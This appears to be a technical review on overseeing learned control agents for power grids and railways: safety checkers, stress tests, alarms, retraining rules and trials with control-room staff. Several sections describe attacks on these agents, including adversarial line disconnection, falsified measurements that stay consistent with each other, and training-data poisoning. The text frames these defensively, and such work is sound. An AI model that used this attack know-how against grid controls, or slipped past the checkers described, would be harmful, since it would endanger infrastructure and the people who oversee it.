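Like the topology agents that Marchesini and colleagues trained, voltage agents do not reliably learn to respect limits. In a test with tightened limits, *PowerZooJax* (2026) counted violations in 8.73 of 48 steps per episode without any control, 4.91 with ordinary learned agents, and 7.94 with agents trained with an explicit safety constraint. A conventional rule that adjusts reactive power according to the voltage did better than the constrained agents, at 5.97. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports a larger improvement, with the monthly violation ratio falling from 1.5–4.3% to below 0.5%, though not to zero.

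Projection can also leave violations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a case where the largest remaining violation was 1.04% of nominal voltage, or about 4 kV on a 400 kV grid. The review concludes that a projection filter needs a separate fallback before anyone can call it a hard guarantee.

A filter can also hide a weak agent. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) warns of "projection dependence", in which an agent never learns to respect limits because the filter corrects it throughout training. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) cautions that people corrected some of its agent's actions during training, so the low violation rates from that period do not show that the agent is safe by itself. An operator should therefore record every veto and test the agent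 in simulation with the filter switched off.

### KI-LOK: when a second checker makes things worse

The German project KI-LOK studied how to certify AI in driverless trains. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, built a demonstrator in which a simulated train crosses a small shunting yard and must obey the signals. A neural network looks for signals in images from videos of the real track. The task differs from dispatching, but the demonstrator shows how barriers can interact.

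The researchers modelled the train and yard in the B method, a mathematical language that railway engineers have long used to specify software and prove it correct. The model includes a safety shield with a map of signal positions. The shield ignores detections where the map shows no signal, and stops the train if the network misses a signal that the map shows. A separate run-time checker uses conventional image processing to confirm each detection, for example by looking for the expected contours. The researchers ran 500 simulations of each combination.

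| Barriers | Runs without a dangerous situation | Average distance, in model units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 |
| Run-time checker | 63.2% | 221 |
| Safety shield | 82.8% | 248 |
| Both | 63.0% | 217 |

Without barriers, the neural network wrongly detected a stop signal almost at once, so the train was perfectly safe but made no progress. Operators therefore need a measure of an agent's useful work alongside any safety figure.

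Adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. The checker removed all false detections, but it also rejected some correct ones. If a signal had first shown "proceed" and then changed back to "stop", the shield no longer protected the train, so the train could pass the signal if the checker wrongly rejected the stop detection. Exempting stop signals from the checker raised the safe share to 80.4%. Here, rejecting an output removed the instruction to stop, so it was less cautious than it had seemed. A grid checker can cause the same problem by vetoing the only action that would relieve an overload.

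### How long the calculations take

In *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment*, Artoisenet and Verstraete (2026) timed their own solver and two open-source programs, pandapower and PowSyBl, on AC calculations for up to 200 line outages on each of three test grids. At each solver's average speed, testing the loss of every line once would take the following processor time.

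| Buses | Lines | pandapower | PowSyBl | New solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 1,751 | 36 seconds | 8 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 6,717 | 7,173 | 8 minutes | 5 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 9,241 | 13,797 | 22 minutes | 15 minutes | 93 seconds |

An operator can divide the contingencies among many processors, so even the slower programs could check a single proposal within a minute or two. The new solver does not yet limit how much reactive power each generator can supply or absorb, and the tests left out outages that split the grid. Real contingency lists also include transformers and power stations. The largest list in *EPIGRIDS* has 132,788 entries.

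The DC approximation is much faster than an AC calculation. *Scalable Iterative Algorithm for Solving Optimal Transmission Switching with De-energization* (2025) cut a full security analysis of a 118-bus grid from 12 seconds to under 10 milliseconds by using linear factors that give the share of each power transfer that flows on each line. NESO says DC results are typically within 1–2% of AC results, but errors can reach about 25%. With an error that large, a line that the DC calculation shows at 90% of its limit could be overloaded. The checker can use DC to discard bad proposals early, but it should not approve any proposal without an AC calculation.

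### What a checker misses

A checker can be wrong because its network model is wrong. Suppose one of the three parallel lines is already open but the model shows it closed. The model puts 60 MW on each line and predicts 90 MW on each remaining line after the agent opens another, but the last line would actually carry all 180 MW. Comparing the model with measurements before the action reveals the error, because the two lines in service each carry 90 MW instead of 60 MW. This comparison cannot reveal a wrong thermal limit, and it could miss errors if the measurements have been manipulated. NESO found that most vendors struggle to connect their tools to the energy management system and instead build a separate copy of the network model, which can then come to differ from the original.

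Power-flow calculations describe the grid after it has settled, so they miss fast dynamics like those of the Iberian blackout. Simulating these dynamics for every proposed action would take too long. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) cites just under 2,000 single contingencies for the French grid, each taking less than a minute to simulate. Simulating them all would take up to 33 hours of processor time per proposed action.

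*High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) tested 57,122 single and double outages, including checks on whether small oscillations would die out. The tests took about five hours on a computing cluster, but operators may need an answer within 15 minutes. An operator can run such studies in advance for the arrangements it intends to permit and write the resulting limits into the envelope.

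Harm can also build up over several permitted actions. Suppose four switching actions raise the worst loading after a contingency from 80% to 86%, 91%, 95% and 99%. Each action passes the check, but a small rise in demand then causes a violation, and restoring the lost margin may take several more steps. The failures that Lehna and colleagues found after many switching actions fit this pattern, so the checker should limit the number of split substations as well as test each action.

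A plan can also stop halfway. NESO points out that operators must carry out an optimal set of switching actions together, because doing only some of them may not bring the expected benefit. If the second of three breakers sticks, the checker has to test the resulting state of the network before it allows the third operation.

Finally, the agent may propose no action. After a storm has disconnected one of the three lines, the agent can stay idle without breaking any rule, but the grid remains insecure. The checker should run its contingency test on "do nothing" at every step, as it does for any other action, and call staff if the test fails.

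### Does a good checker make the agent unnecessary?

Even if a checker reliably tells safe actions from unsafe ones, an operator still needs a person or a learned agent to choose among the safe ones. Railway interlockings have blocked dangerous routes for well over a century, and dispatchers still have to decide which train goes first. In Malik's tests on the 14-substation grid under normal conditions, random actions behind a filter kept the grid running for 102 steps on average, while the learned agent kept it running for 164 without a filter and 188 with one.

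Finding a good action also takes far more computing than checking one. On the 1,354-bus grid, PowSyBl would need about 8 seconds of processor time to test one action against the loss of each line, and 77 seconds to test an agent's ten best actions. Testing all 2,030 actions from *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* would take more than four hours.

But a conventional program can also propose actions. In that study, a search that simulated every action without contingencies and chose the one with the lowest loading scored 37.91, compared with 43.84 for the agent that had learned from the search's results. The search looked only one step ahead, and an optimiser such as ToOp is a much stronger alternative to the agent.

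The objection is largely right for the congestion agent described earlier, which has 40 permitted switching actions. On a grid of this size, the checker could test all 40 in about five minutes on one processor, or in seconds on 40 processors, and offer staff the best action. A learned agent becomes useful when the remedy takes several actions in a row. Forty actions allow 64,000 sequences of three, and testing the final state of each would take about 137 hours of processor time. An operator comparing an agent with conventional software should therefore include cases that need such sequences and give both the same computing time.

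## Preparing for bad data, attacks and changes to the network

The agent and the checker both rely on measurements, forecasts and a model of the network. If any of these is wrong, a harmful proposal can pass every step of the check. The network also keeps changing after training, so the agent meets conditions that differ from those in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. Operators should test the agent and the checker together, using deliberately bad inputs, and repeat the tests whenever the agent or the network changes.

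Lefebvre Renard and colleagues distinguish generalisation from robustness. A model generalises if it performs well on data it has not seen. It is robust if its output stays the same when somebody disturbs an input in a specified way. That definition of robustness does not fully suit control agents, because some disturbances should change their output. A 1% measurement error should not change the agent's switching action, but a breaker that has really opened probably should. A test plan therefore has to state the expected response to each fault.

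### A stress-test plan

| Condition | Fault to inject | Expected response | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or stale measurements | Freeze a line's loading or a train's position for 15 minutes | The checker spots the old time stamp and the agent hands over | The agent carries on as if the value were current |
| Wrong switch position | Show an open breaker as closed, or a blocked track as free | Measured flows contradict the model, or the agent replans after the interlocking refuses a route | The proposal passes, or the agent keeps requesting the same route |
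| Forecast error | Use the largest wind error of the past three years, or extend a closure by 40 minutes | The agent revises its plan in time | Staff learn of the problem too late for a remedy |
| Several outages at once | Remove two lines within ten minutes, or two switches at one station | The agent finds a remedy or hands over early | It tries one action after another until time runs out |
| Unseen topology or timetable | Load next month's maintenance outages or next year's timetable | Performance holds up, or an alarm sounds | Performance falls without an alarm |
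| Deliberate manipulation | Feed in false but consistent measurements, or disconnect the most critical lines | A comparison with independent data exposes the false values, and the agent copes with the outages or hands over | The agent and the checker both accept the false data, or a single outage leads to collapse |

The operator should inject each fault at several sizes and at awkward times, such as the evening peak. It should also combine faults, because a storm can take out lines and communication links together.

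Stale data can hide a problem until it is too late. Suppose a line's measurement freezes at 85% of its limit while its actual loading rises by one percentage point a minute. The line reaches its limit after 15 minutes, but an agent that acts only above 95% still reads 85% and does nothing. On a railway, the interlocking detects trains with its own equipment, so a frozen position in the traffic management system does not cause a collision, but the agent may hold other trains for one that has already passed.

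Random errors are easier to catch than deliberate ones because they usually contradict other measurements, whereas an attacker can choose false readings that agree with each other. In the triangle grid from the first section, A–C carries 133 MW against a limit of 120 MW. If an attacker changed only that reading to 113 MW, the reported flows out of A would clearly no longer add up to the 300 MW produced there. But the attacker could also report that A produces 270 MW, that C consumes 70 MW, and that A–B and C–B carry 157 MW and 43 MW. These figures satisfy the power-flow equations, so a check for consistency alone would accept them while the line stayed overloaded.

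The operator might still notice that C's reported demand is 30 MW below its forecast, but meters that send their data over a separate channel would provide stronger evidence. The stress test should include false data of this kind, prepared by someone who knows the network model.

### What attacks do to grid agents

Published attacks on topology agents mostly disconnect lines and do not falsify the measurements. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) introduced an opponent that sees the same data as the agent and can disconnect a line at each step. Training against this opponent was meant to teach the agent to withstand such losses without having to simulate them in operation.

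In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested how well winning agents from the 2020 competitions coped with a more skilful attacker. They trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reducing the agent's reward. It could attack only about a sixth of the lines, and at most once every 50 steps, or roughly four hours. The researchers had already excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The table gives the average number of five-minute steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864.

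| Agent and grid | No attack | Random line | Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 substations | 813 | 343 | 322 | 160 |
| KAIST, larger grid | 738 | 55 | 44 | 35 |
| PARL, larger grid | 864 | 104 | 155 | 7 |

The PARL agent completed every episode without attacks, but lasted only 35 minutes on average against the learned attacker. Even random disconnections shortened its survival by 88%. A transmission grid should survive the loss of any one listed line, so these results show a serious weakness in the agents, the test grids or both. An operator should therefore not choose an agent by its score under normal conditions.

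Keeping the agent's parameters secret would not have prevented these attacks. Pan and colleagues trained an attacker against the KAIST agent and then used it on another competition agent, NANYANG. NANYANG's survival fell from 451 steps to 98, compared with 186 against an attacker trained on NANYANG itself. The attacker had apparently learned which lines matter to the grid, and an outsider with a reasonable model of the network could learn the same thing.

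The researchers then retrained the KAIST agent on the larger grid while the attacker disconnected lines. The retrained agent completed every episode when there were no attacks. Under the learned attack, it survived for 333 steps, compared with 46 for an agent without this training. An agent trained against random disconnections instead survived for only 24. Training on many random outages can therefore leave an agent unprepared for the worst ones.

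The improvement is large, but 333 steps is only 28 hours of a three-day episode. The test also used the same attacker as training, and a new attacker might find other weaknesses. An operator should train a new attacker against each version of its agent and add the most damaging outages to the test set.

AI4REALNET uses programs called perturbation agents to simulate failures and cyberattacks. To test how a control agent handles faulty data, such a program has to alter the data the agent reads without changing the simulated network. The loss is the difference in performance between runs with and without the fault, and the recovery time is how long performance takes to return to normal. The progress report on CORDIS describes these measures but gives no figures for the losses.

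### Less evidence on railway agents

The project's publication list on CORDIS includes a paper on the robustness of agents that manage grid congestion, but none on the robustness of railway agents. The closest measurements for dispatching are about timetables. In tests by Castagna and colleagues, mixing train speeds reduced crowding, because slow trains lengthen the simulated episode and spread out departures and arrivals. Flatland's documentation had described mixed speeds as an extra difficulty.

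A new timetable could make the network much more crowded even if the number of trains stays the same. The infrastructure manager should compare the timetable with the agent's training data, checking the peak number of trains running at once, the spacing between them and the order in which they meet at junctions. If the training data doesn't cover these conditions, the agent needs new tests even if the track is unchanged.

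The infrastructure manager can itself measure how much worse the agent performs with bad data. It could run the agent on the same disrupted day with correct data, then with one train's position two minutes out of date, and then with that position five minutes out of date. If total delay rises from 200 minutes to 210 and then 320, the agent tolerates data two minutes old but not five, and the envelope should require the agent to be suspended at some data age between the two. The manager should count deadlocks separately, because a single blocked line can matter more than a moderate rise in delay.

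### Recognising unfamiliar input

Neural networks produce an output for any input, even one unlike anything in training, so an agent needs a separate signal that its output may be unreliable. One method is to train an ensemble, which is several networks that learn the same task from different starting points. Their outputs tend to be close in situations that resemble the training data and to differ elsewhere. If five networks estimate an action's value at 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 9.8, the operator has some reason to trust the estimate. Values of 3, 17, 9, 14 and 6 suggest an unfamiliar state.

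Disagreement among the networks is different from ordinary risk. On a gusty day, all five may correctly predict the same wide range of outcomes, which more training would not narrow. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) separates the two in simulated local grids. A conventional optimiser takes over from the agent when the networks disagree too much. The tests included unusual weather, household demand data from London and falsified measurements.

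With a threshold that caught 95% of unusual episodes, the ensemble of 11 networks wrongly flagged 5.8% of ordinary ones. Simpler methods that compare new data with the training data did nearly as well, and the best of them wrongly flagged 5.9%. But the ensemble was much better at showing which unusual episodes would reduce the agent's performance. Disagreement among its networks had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward, while the simpler scores had slightly negative correlations. A heatwave can look very unusual without causing the agent any trouble, so an operator should prefer an alarm that tracks the loss of performance.

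Falsified measurements were harder to recognise. Disagreement within the ensemble generally rose when the attacker knew the agent's parameters, but it rose clearly in only some of the 24 hourly steps when the attacker could only query the agent. An ensemble therefore does not replace checking measurements against independent data.

Evidential networks estimate uncertainty with a single network, which needs less computing. For a choice among *K* actions, the network assigns each action an amount of evidence *e*, and the network's uncertainty is *K*/(*K* + total *e*). With three actions, the uncertainty is 3/3, or 1, when there is no evidence, and 3/30, or 0.1, when the evidence totals 27. However, the network has to learn to assign little evidence when inputs are unfamiliar, and it isn't guaranteed to do so.

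Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold for any such score by comparing it with scores from ordinary data kept out of training. With *n* of these calibration scores, the new score's p-value is *p* = (1 + the number at least as high as the new score)/(*n* + 1). With 999 calibration scores and a 1% threshold, the alarm sounds if no more than nine of them equal or exceed the new score. A 0.1% threshold needs at least 999 calibration scores, because *p* cannot be lower than 1/(*n* + 1).

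The same idea can give a range for a forecast. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) predicts a range for regional power outages that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − *α*, where the user chooses the error rate *α*. The guarantee does not depend on a particular statistical distribution, but *GridAnchor* (2026) notes that it requires exchangeability, meaning that the new data and the calibration data could have arrived in any order. A threshold calibrated in spring may therefore trigger far too many alarms in winter.

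The guarantee also limits only false alarms, so the stress tests have to measure how many dangerous states the alarm misses. If a program tests 200 measurements separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each, it will raise two false alarms per scan on average. *GridAnchor*, which checks the messages that agents in local grids send each other, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

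Operators can also predict failure directly. The failure predictor by Lehna and colleagues kept its 87% accuracy on separate data from the competition's organisers. But 16 of its 30 most important inputs measured how long a line had already been overloaded, so it partly detects trouble that staff can already see. The type of agent was also among those 30 inputs, so operators should probably retrain the predictor whenever they replace the agent.

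Grid operators can try some of these tools. Bessa's *AINETUS* presents an open-source platform from the AI4REALNET project, with alarms for predicted failure and uncertainty. The project planned releases for March and September 2026 and March 2027. The project's railway example is not part of the platform, so a railway infrastructure manager would have to build its own alarms.

### What an alarm threshold costs

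The table compares two made-up thresholds for an agent that makes 105,120 decisions a year and meets ten unfamiliar situations. Staff need 15 minutes to deal with each false alarm.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| False alarms a year | 1,051 | 105 |
| Staff time on false alarms | 263 hours | 26 hours |
| Unfamiliar situations caught | 9.5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

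The sensitive threshold catches 1.5 more situations a year but takes 237 more hours, or about 158 hours for each extra situation caught. If every false alarm also led staff to order €2,000 of precautionary redispatch, the sensitive threshold would cost about €1.9 million more a year. It may still be worth using if the checker would miss the agent's mistakes in those situations. If the checker would catch most of them, the strict threshold is probably better.

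False alarms also tend to come in groups. A hot afternoon can produce 36 in three hours, and staff should receive them as one continuing alarm. The agent should stay suspended throughout, because switching it on and off every few minutes would leave staff unsure who is in charge.

Zhang's tests indicate how often a cautious agent may have to hand control to an optimiser. With a threshold set to miss 10% of critical calibration states, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94% of the excess constraint violations. With the threshold set to miss 20%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88%. An operator that saw such figures in ordinary service should consider whether to run the optimiser all the time.

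### Securing the data, the model and the commands

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight other agencies in seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The risks it names include process models that drift over time and AI that leads to safety processes being bypassed. Both apply to learned agents, since a policy can become outdated and tired staff may start to rely on its advice instead of the N-1 check. The guidance is not binding, so an operator has to turn it into its own access rules.

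An attacker who can edit the training data can train the agent to make mistakes. For example, an attacker could delete every case in which a certain line failed, which would leave the agent unprepared for that failure. The operator should record the source of each dataset, restrict who can change it and keep an untouched copy.

Operators need to protect model files mainly against replacement. Before loading a policy, the control system should compute the file's cryptographic fingerprint and check that it matches the approved version's. Keeping the files secret also makes an attacker's work harder, but it helps less because attacks transferred well between agents in experiments by Pan and colleagues.

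The command channel needs the strictest rules, because a false command can bypass the agent. Only the checker should be able to send the agent's commands to equipment, and the agent should have no write access to the checker, its limits or its logs. Staff also need to be able to cut the channel even if the agent's computer has failed or an attacker controls it.

The EU's network code on cybersecurity for electricity (Regulation 2024/1366) applies to organisations whose compromise could disrupt cross-border electricity flows. They must assess cyber risks regularly, apply security controls and extend some of these to their suppliers. They must also report a serious cyberattack within four hours of establishing that it is reportable. A transmission system operator's control-room systems will normally fall within the strictest category, and an agent connected to them should be included in the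 same risk assessment. The supplier controls matter if an outside company trains the agent or updates it remotely.

Railway infrastructure managers fall under the NIS 2 directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If a grid agent is high-risk under the AI Act, its provider must also take measures against corrupted training data and pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Ordinary security reviews may not cover these requirements.

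### Keeping up with a changing network

Grid operators take lines out for maintenance every day. The 118-substation test grid has 186 lines, so there are 17,205 ways to remove two of them. An agent cannot practise on all of these equally, but the operator usually knows the next day's planned outages, so it can test the agent overnight on the next day's topology and suspend the agent for the day if it fails. A new power station or line needs more work, because it changes the inputs the agent receives and perhaps the actions the agent should consider.

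European railways change their timetables every December. Infrastructure managers have the new timetable months earlier, so they can retrain the agent before the change. Records of real delays under the new timetable will be scarce in the first weeks, so it may be sensible to return the agent temporarily to advisory mode. Large construction works can disrupt the old traffic patterns just as much and need the same preparation.

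Every retrained policy should have its own version number, even if its developers changed only the data. The version record needs to include the policy file, training code, datasets, simulator, network model, reward, random seeds, operating envelope and test results. It also needs to include the alarm threshold, because separately trained ensembles produce scores on different scales. Zhang had to calibrate the threshold for each model. Reusing an old threshold with a new policy could silence the alarm or make it sound constantly.

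A fixed regression suite is a set of test cases that engineers run on every new version. It should include past disturbances, failures from earlier tests, planted data faults and ordinary days. A new version can solve more cases overall and still fail some that the old version solved. For example, if the old version solves 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one solves 960, the new one may have solved 30 that the old one failed and failed 20 that the old one solved. Engineers should examine those 20, and a new failure in a safety-critical case should block the release.

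Developers should not see the test cases their agent has to pass. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a poor version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions will pass. The operator should record failed attempts and keep a second set of recent cases for the final decision.

After release, the operator needs to monitor the inputs, the simulator's errors and the agent's results for drift. The checker's rejection rate is a convenient measure. Suppose the checker normally rejects ten of 500 proposals a month, or 2%. A month with 15 rejections could easily be chance, since 15 or more would occur about one month in 12. Chance would produce 19 or more in fewer than one month in 100, so the operator should investigate a month with 19. An unusually stormy month can also raise the rate, so the operator should compare months with similar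 conditions before blaming the agent.

The rejection rate can be low even when the agent or the checker's network model is outdated. An outdated agent may make fewer proposals, and a checker with an outdated model may accept bad ones. Operators could detect the checker's outdated model by comparing predicted flows or train times with measurements after each action.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the agent when a new one performs badly. The operator should keep the earlier version ready and test it on the current network, because it may not account for a substation that opened last month. If it fails the test, the fallback should be conventional software or staff. Replacing the new version does not undo its last actions, so the operator has to check that the earlier version can handle the current topology or train positions before it takes over.

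### When retraining needs a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, which means changed in a way that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A grid operator can therefore save work by describing its retraining procedure in the first assessment. The description should specify the data sources, permitted changes, tests and conditions for rejecting a version.

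The Common Safety Method has no equivalent list of planned changes, so each retraining that affects safety needs a separate decision on whether the change is significant. Ten small retrainings could together change the agent's behaviour considerably. The infrastructure manager should therefore compare each version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that was fully assessed.

The table gives a reasonable reading of the rules, which authorities have yet to test on such agents.

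| Change | High-risk grid agent, AI Act | Railway dispatching agent, Common Safety Method |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data by the planned procedure | No new assessment if the agent still complies | Usually not significant by itself, but counts towards later decisions |
| New type of input or learning algorithm | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | Depends on novelty, complexity and possible harm |
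| More permitted actions or a larger area | New assessment likely unless planned | Often significant |
| Move from advice to closed-loop control | New assessment | Significant |

The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 divides an AI system's life into seven stages, including re-evaluation after the system has entered operation. Each stage needs its own approach to assessing robustness, so a test from before the first release cannot cover an agent's whole life.

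### Freezing the model or letting it learn in service

A frozen policy may perform worse as the network changes, but the operator can reproduce its decisions and compare them with earlier results. A policy that keeps learning could adapt sooner to a new wind farm or a lasting change in passenger numbers, but it could also learn from a faulty sensor's readings or from live data that an attacker has influenced.

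An agent can also learn only a limited amount from live operation. Reinforcement learning agents improve by trying different actions, but a control room cannot let an agent open breakers just to see what happens. If the agent tries only actions it already favours, it learns little about the alternatives. It may also forget how to handle rare winter faults while it adjusts to a long, quiet summer.

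Continual learning also makes testing harder. If an agent changed every night, repeating the earlier test of 3.15 million simulated decisions would take 100 computers about 17.5 hours a day, and no version would last long enough for a month of shadow running.

Operators should freeze the policy in service and let a separate copy learn from recent data in a simulator. Engineers can release that copy after it passes the regression tests, perhaps every three months on a grid and before each new timetable on a railway. A sudden change to the network may require an earlier release. Until the new version passes its tests, the operator can tighten the old version's operating limits or switch it off.

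## Trials with control-room staff

After the agent, the checker and the alarms have passed their tests, the operator must also test whether staff make better decisions with the agent than without it. When staff approve each action, their review is the last safeguard before it reaches the equipment, so it needs testing too.

### Why approval does not prove safety

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. People may then follow wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call an error of commission. They may also miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which is called an error of omission.

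In a small demonstration, Dziho (2026) trained a model to predict which nodes of a network were at risk of voltage problems. The work appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas. The model flagged 18 of 45 test nodes, and 16 of those were at risk. It missed five other nodes that were also at risk. An operator who checks every flagged node can dismiss the two false alarms, but will find the five missed nodes only by also checking the nodes the model classified as normal.

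Experienced people also make both kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found them among airline pilots in a flight-simulator study published in 1998. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly reduce the errors. Some pilots later remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared, so interviews are not a reliable way for an operator to find out what staff checked.

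Acceptance rates are poor evidence of how carefully dispatchers check an agent's proposals. Suppose an agent makes a proposal every five minutes and one in 50 is wrong. A dispatcher who catches every mistake accepts 98% of the proposals, while one who approves everything unread accepts 100% and is right 98% of the time. Careful checking finds a mistake only about once every four hours on average, so even a conscientious dispatcher will be tempted to spend less time on it.

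Staff can also lose situational awareness, their knowledge of the network's current state and where it is heading. A dispatcher who approved a plan instead of making it may not know why a freight train is waiting in a loop. The agents described earlier hand back control when measurements are missing or no permitted action helps. Staff then have to take over at a difficult moment, possibly after hours with little reason to follow the details.

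### What NERC expects

In its November 2024 white paper, NERC holds that operators should have the final say, and considers what information people and machines need about each other. On the human side, the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues requires staff to understand the network, the AI's abilities and limits, their own strengths and weaknesses, and how their co-workers' decisions affect one another.

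Before a trial, an operator can partly test whether staff are ready to supervise the agent by describing ten situations to them and asking whether it would cope with each. If they expect it to handle a missing measurement that would make it fail, they are not ready. The agent also needs information that staff have. For example, if a field crew has asked by telephone for a breaker to stay open, someone has to enter that restriction before the agent can take it into account.

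The white paper is not a mandatory standard, and NERC's later plans do not yet provide one. According to NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft from August, most standards work in the next three years will concern large computing loads, cloud technologies and AI tools. NERC expects to complete nine projects before it moves to a new process for writing standards, which it expects to be fully in place in the second half of 2027. None of the nine deals with AI advice in control rooms.

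More practical guidance may come from SAFERai.power, an initiative led by EPRI with NERC among its founding members. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes plans for an open-source assessment toolkit, templates for documenting evidence, and a risk framework that covers levels of autonomy. Until these are available, Dziho advises operators to fit AI into the existing NERC rules and have people review its recommendations. Operators that do this still have to measure how well the review works.

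### Designing the trial

The participants should be experienced staff from several shift teams who did not help develop the agent. They need to work full shifts in a realistic simulator, with telephone calls, routine paperwork and long quiet periods, because a one-hour demonstration will not show what happens to their attention after six hours.

Each participant should work some shifts with the agent and some with only the usual tools. The scenarios should be equally difficult but not identical, and half the participants should start with the agent so that practice does not favour either condition. A third condition, in which a conventional optimiser supplies the advice through the same screen, would show whether any benefit comes from the learned agent or from having an advisory tool of any kind. Staff should know that the trial includes wrong advice, but not when it will appear.

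The checker would normally run before staff see a proposal, so most planted errors should be ones it cannot catch. On a grid, the agent and the checker might both use an outdated thermal limit while a note in the shift log gives the correct one. On a railway, the agent might hold a train until its driver has no permitted working time left. If the trial includes only errors the checker would stop, staff may do well at a task they will rarely face.

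| Measure | How to collect it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | Grid: worst loading after a listed loss, redispatch cost, switching operations. Railway: total delay, missed connections, blocked trains | Staff do no better with the agent than without it |
| Detection of bad advice | Share of planted errors that staff reject, and share of good proposals that they reject | Staff reject good and bad proposals about equally often |
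| Time to take over | Minutes from the handover to a correct action | The slowest staff act too late |
| Workload | Short hourly questionnaire, and time taken to answer routine calls | Calls go unanswered while staff read proposals |
| Skill retention | Similar problems solved without the agent, before the trial and months later | Results fall further than in a group that never used it |

A detection rate, the share of bad proposals that staff reject, means little without the share of good proposals they reject. Suppose one dispatcher rejects nine of ten bad proposals and 45 of 90 good ones, while another rejects eight of the bad ones and five of the good ones. The first catches one more mistake but rejects 40 more good proposals. The operator should also record what staff do after rejecting a proposal, since catching a mistake does not help if the replacement is just as bad.

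Operators need separate results for shifts with good advice and shifts with bad advice. An agent that saves ten minutes of delay on most days can look excellent on average even if its rare mistakes leave trains stranded. To measure the harm from bad advice, the operator can give other participants the same situation without advice and compare their decisions with those of the staff who received it.

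### How many wrong recommendations to plant

If staff catch a share *p* of *n* independent errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table assumes a true detection rate of 80%.

| Planted errors | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 percentage points |
| 30 | ±14 |
| 62 | ±10 |
| 246 | ±5 |

A margin of ten points is probably enough for a first trial, but 62 errors are too few to achieve it if each participant sees several. Some people are more careful than others, so two responses from the same person provide less information than one response from each of two people. If each person sees *m* errors and the correlation between the same person's responses is *ρ*, the effective number of responses is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.1, twelve participants who each see ten errors provide 120 responses, equivalent to about 63 independent ones.

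Showing those twelve people more errors soon stops improving the estimate. If responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the twelve can never give more information than 120 independent responses would, so the margin of error stays above seven points. To get a more precise estimate, the operator has to recruit more staff for the trial.

The errors must also be rare enough to be realistic. If one proposal in 50 is wrong, each participant has to see 500 proposals to encounter ten errors. At one proposal every five minutes, that takes just over five eight-hour shifts per person, or more than 60 shifts in total. Planting an error in every tenth proposal would cut this to about one shift each. But staff who see a mistake every 50 minutes will be more alert, and the trial will overestimate how many they would catch in service.

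The operator should report separately how each person responds to their first planted error, which comes after a long run of good advice. Twelve people provide only twelve such responses, but these can still reveal a serious weakness. If nine of the twelve miss the error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 43% to 95%.

Staff are a weak barrier compared with software, even when they detect most wrong proposals. If they catch 80%, one in five still gets through, whereas the automatic check in the earlier calculation had to let through fewer than one harmful proposal in 1,000. Staff are most useful when they have information that the check lacks.

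### Surprise handovers

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the "last time to decide" as the latest moment at which a decision can still work, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs. In the earlier handover example, that moment came 20 minutes after the forecast, and staff were assumed to need ten of those minutes to understand the situation.

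A trial replaces that assumption with a measurement. Suppose half the participants are ready within ten minutes, but one in ten needs more than 18. To give nine in ten enough time, the agent would have to hand over within two minutes of the forecast. The operator should therefore set the handover time by the slow cases, not the average. If a trial includes 29 independent handovers, the operator can be 95% confident that the longest time observed will be enough for at least 90% of future ones. Twelve people doing three handovers each would give 36, although these would not be fully independent.

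Some of the handovers should come without warning, late in a shift or during another incident. Others should involve missing data, so that staff have to work out what data the agent had. The operator can also pause the simulator just before a handover, blank the screens and ask staff which lines are closest to their limits or which trains are waiting for each other. If staff cannot answer, they had lost track of the network before the handover.

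Railway staff often have more time to make decisions than grid staff. Mussi and colleagues report that accidents and technical failures can require decisions within minutes, while staff may have anything from minutes to a few hours to adjust to a temporary obstruction. Railway trials should therefore closely assess the quality of the recovery plan, and grid trials should closely assess whether staff acted in time.

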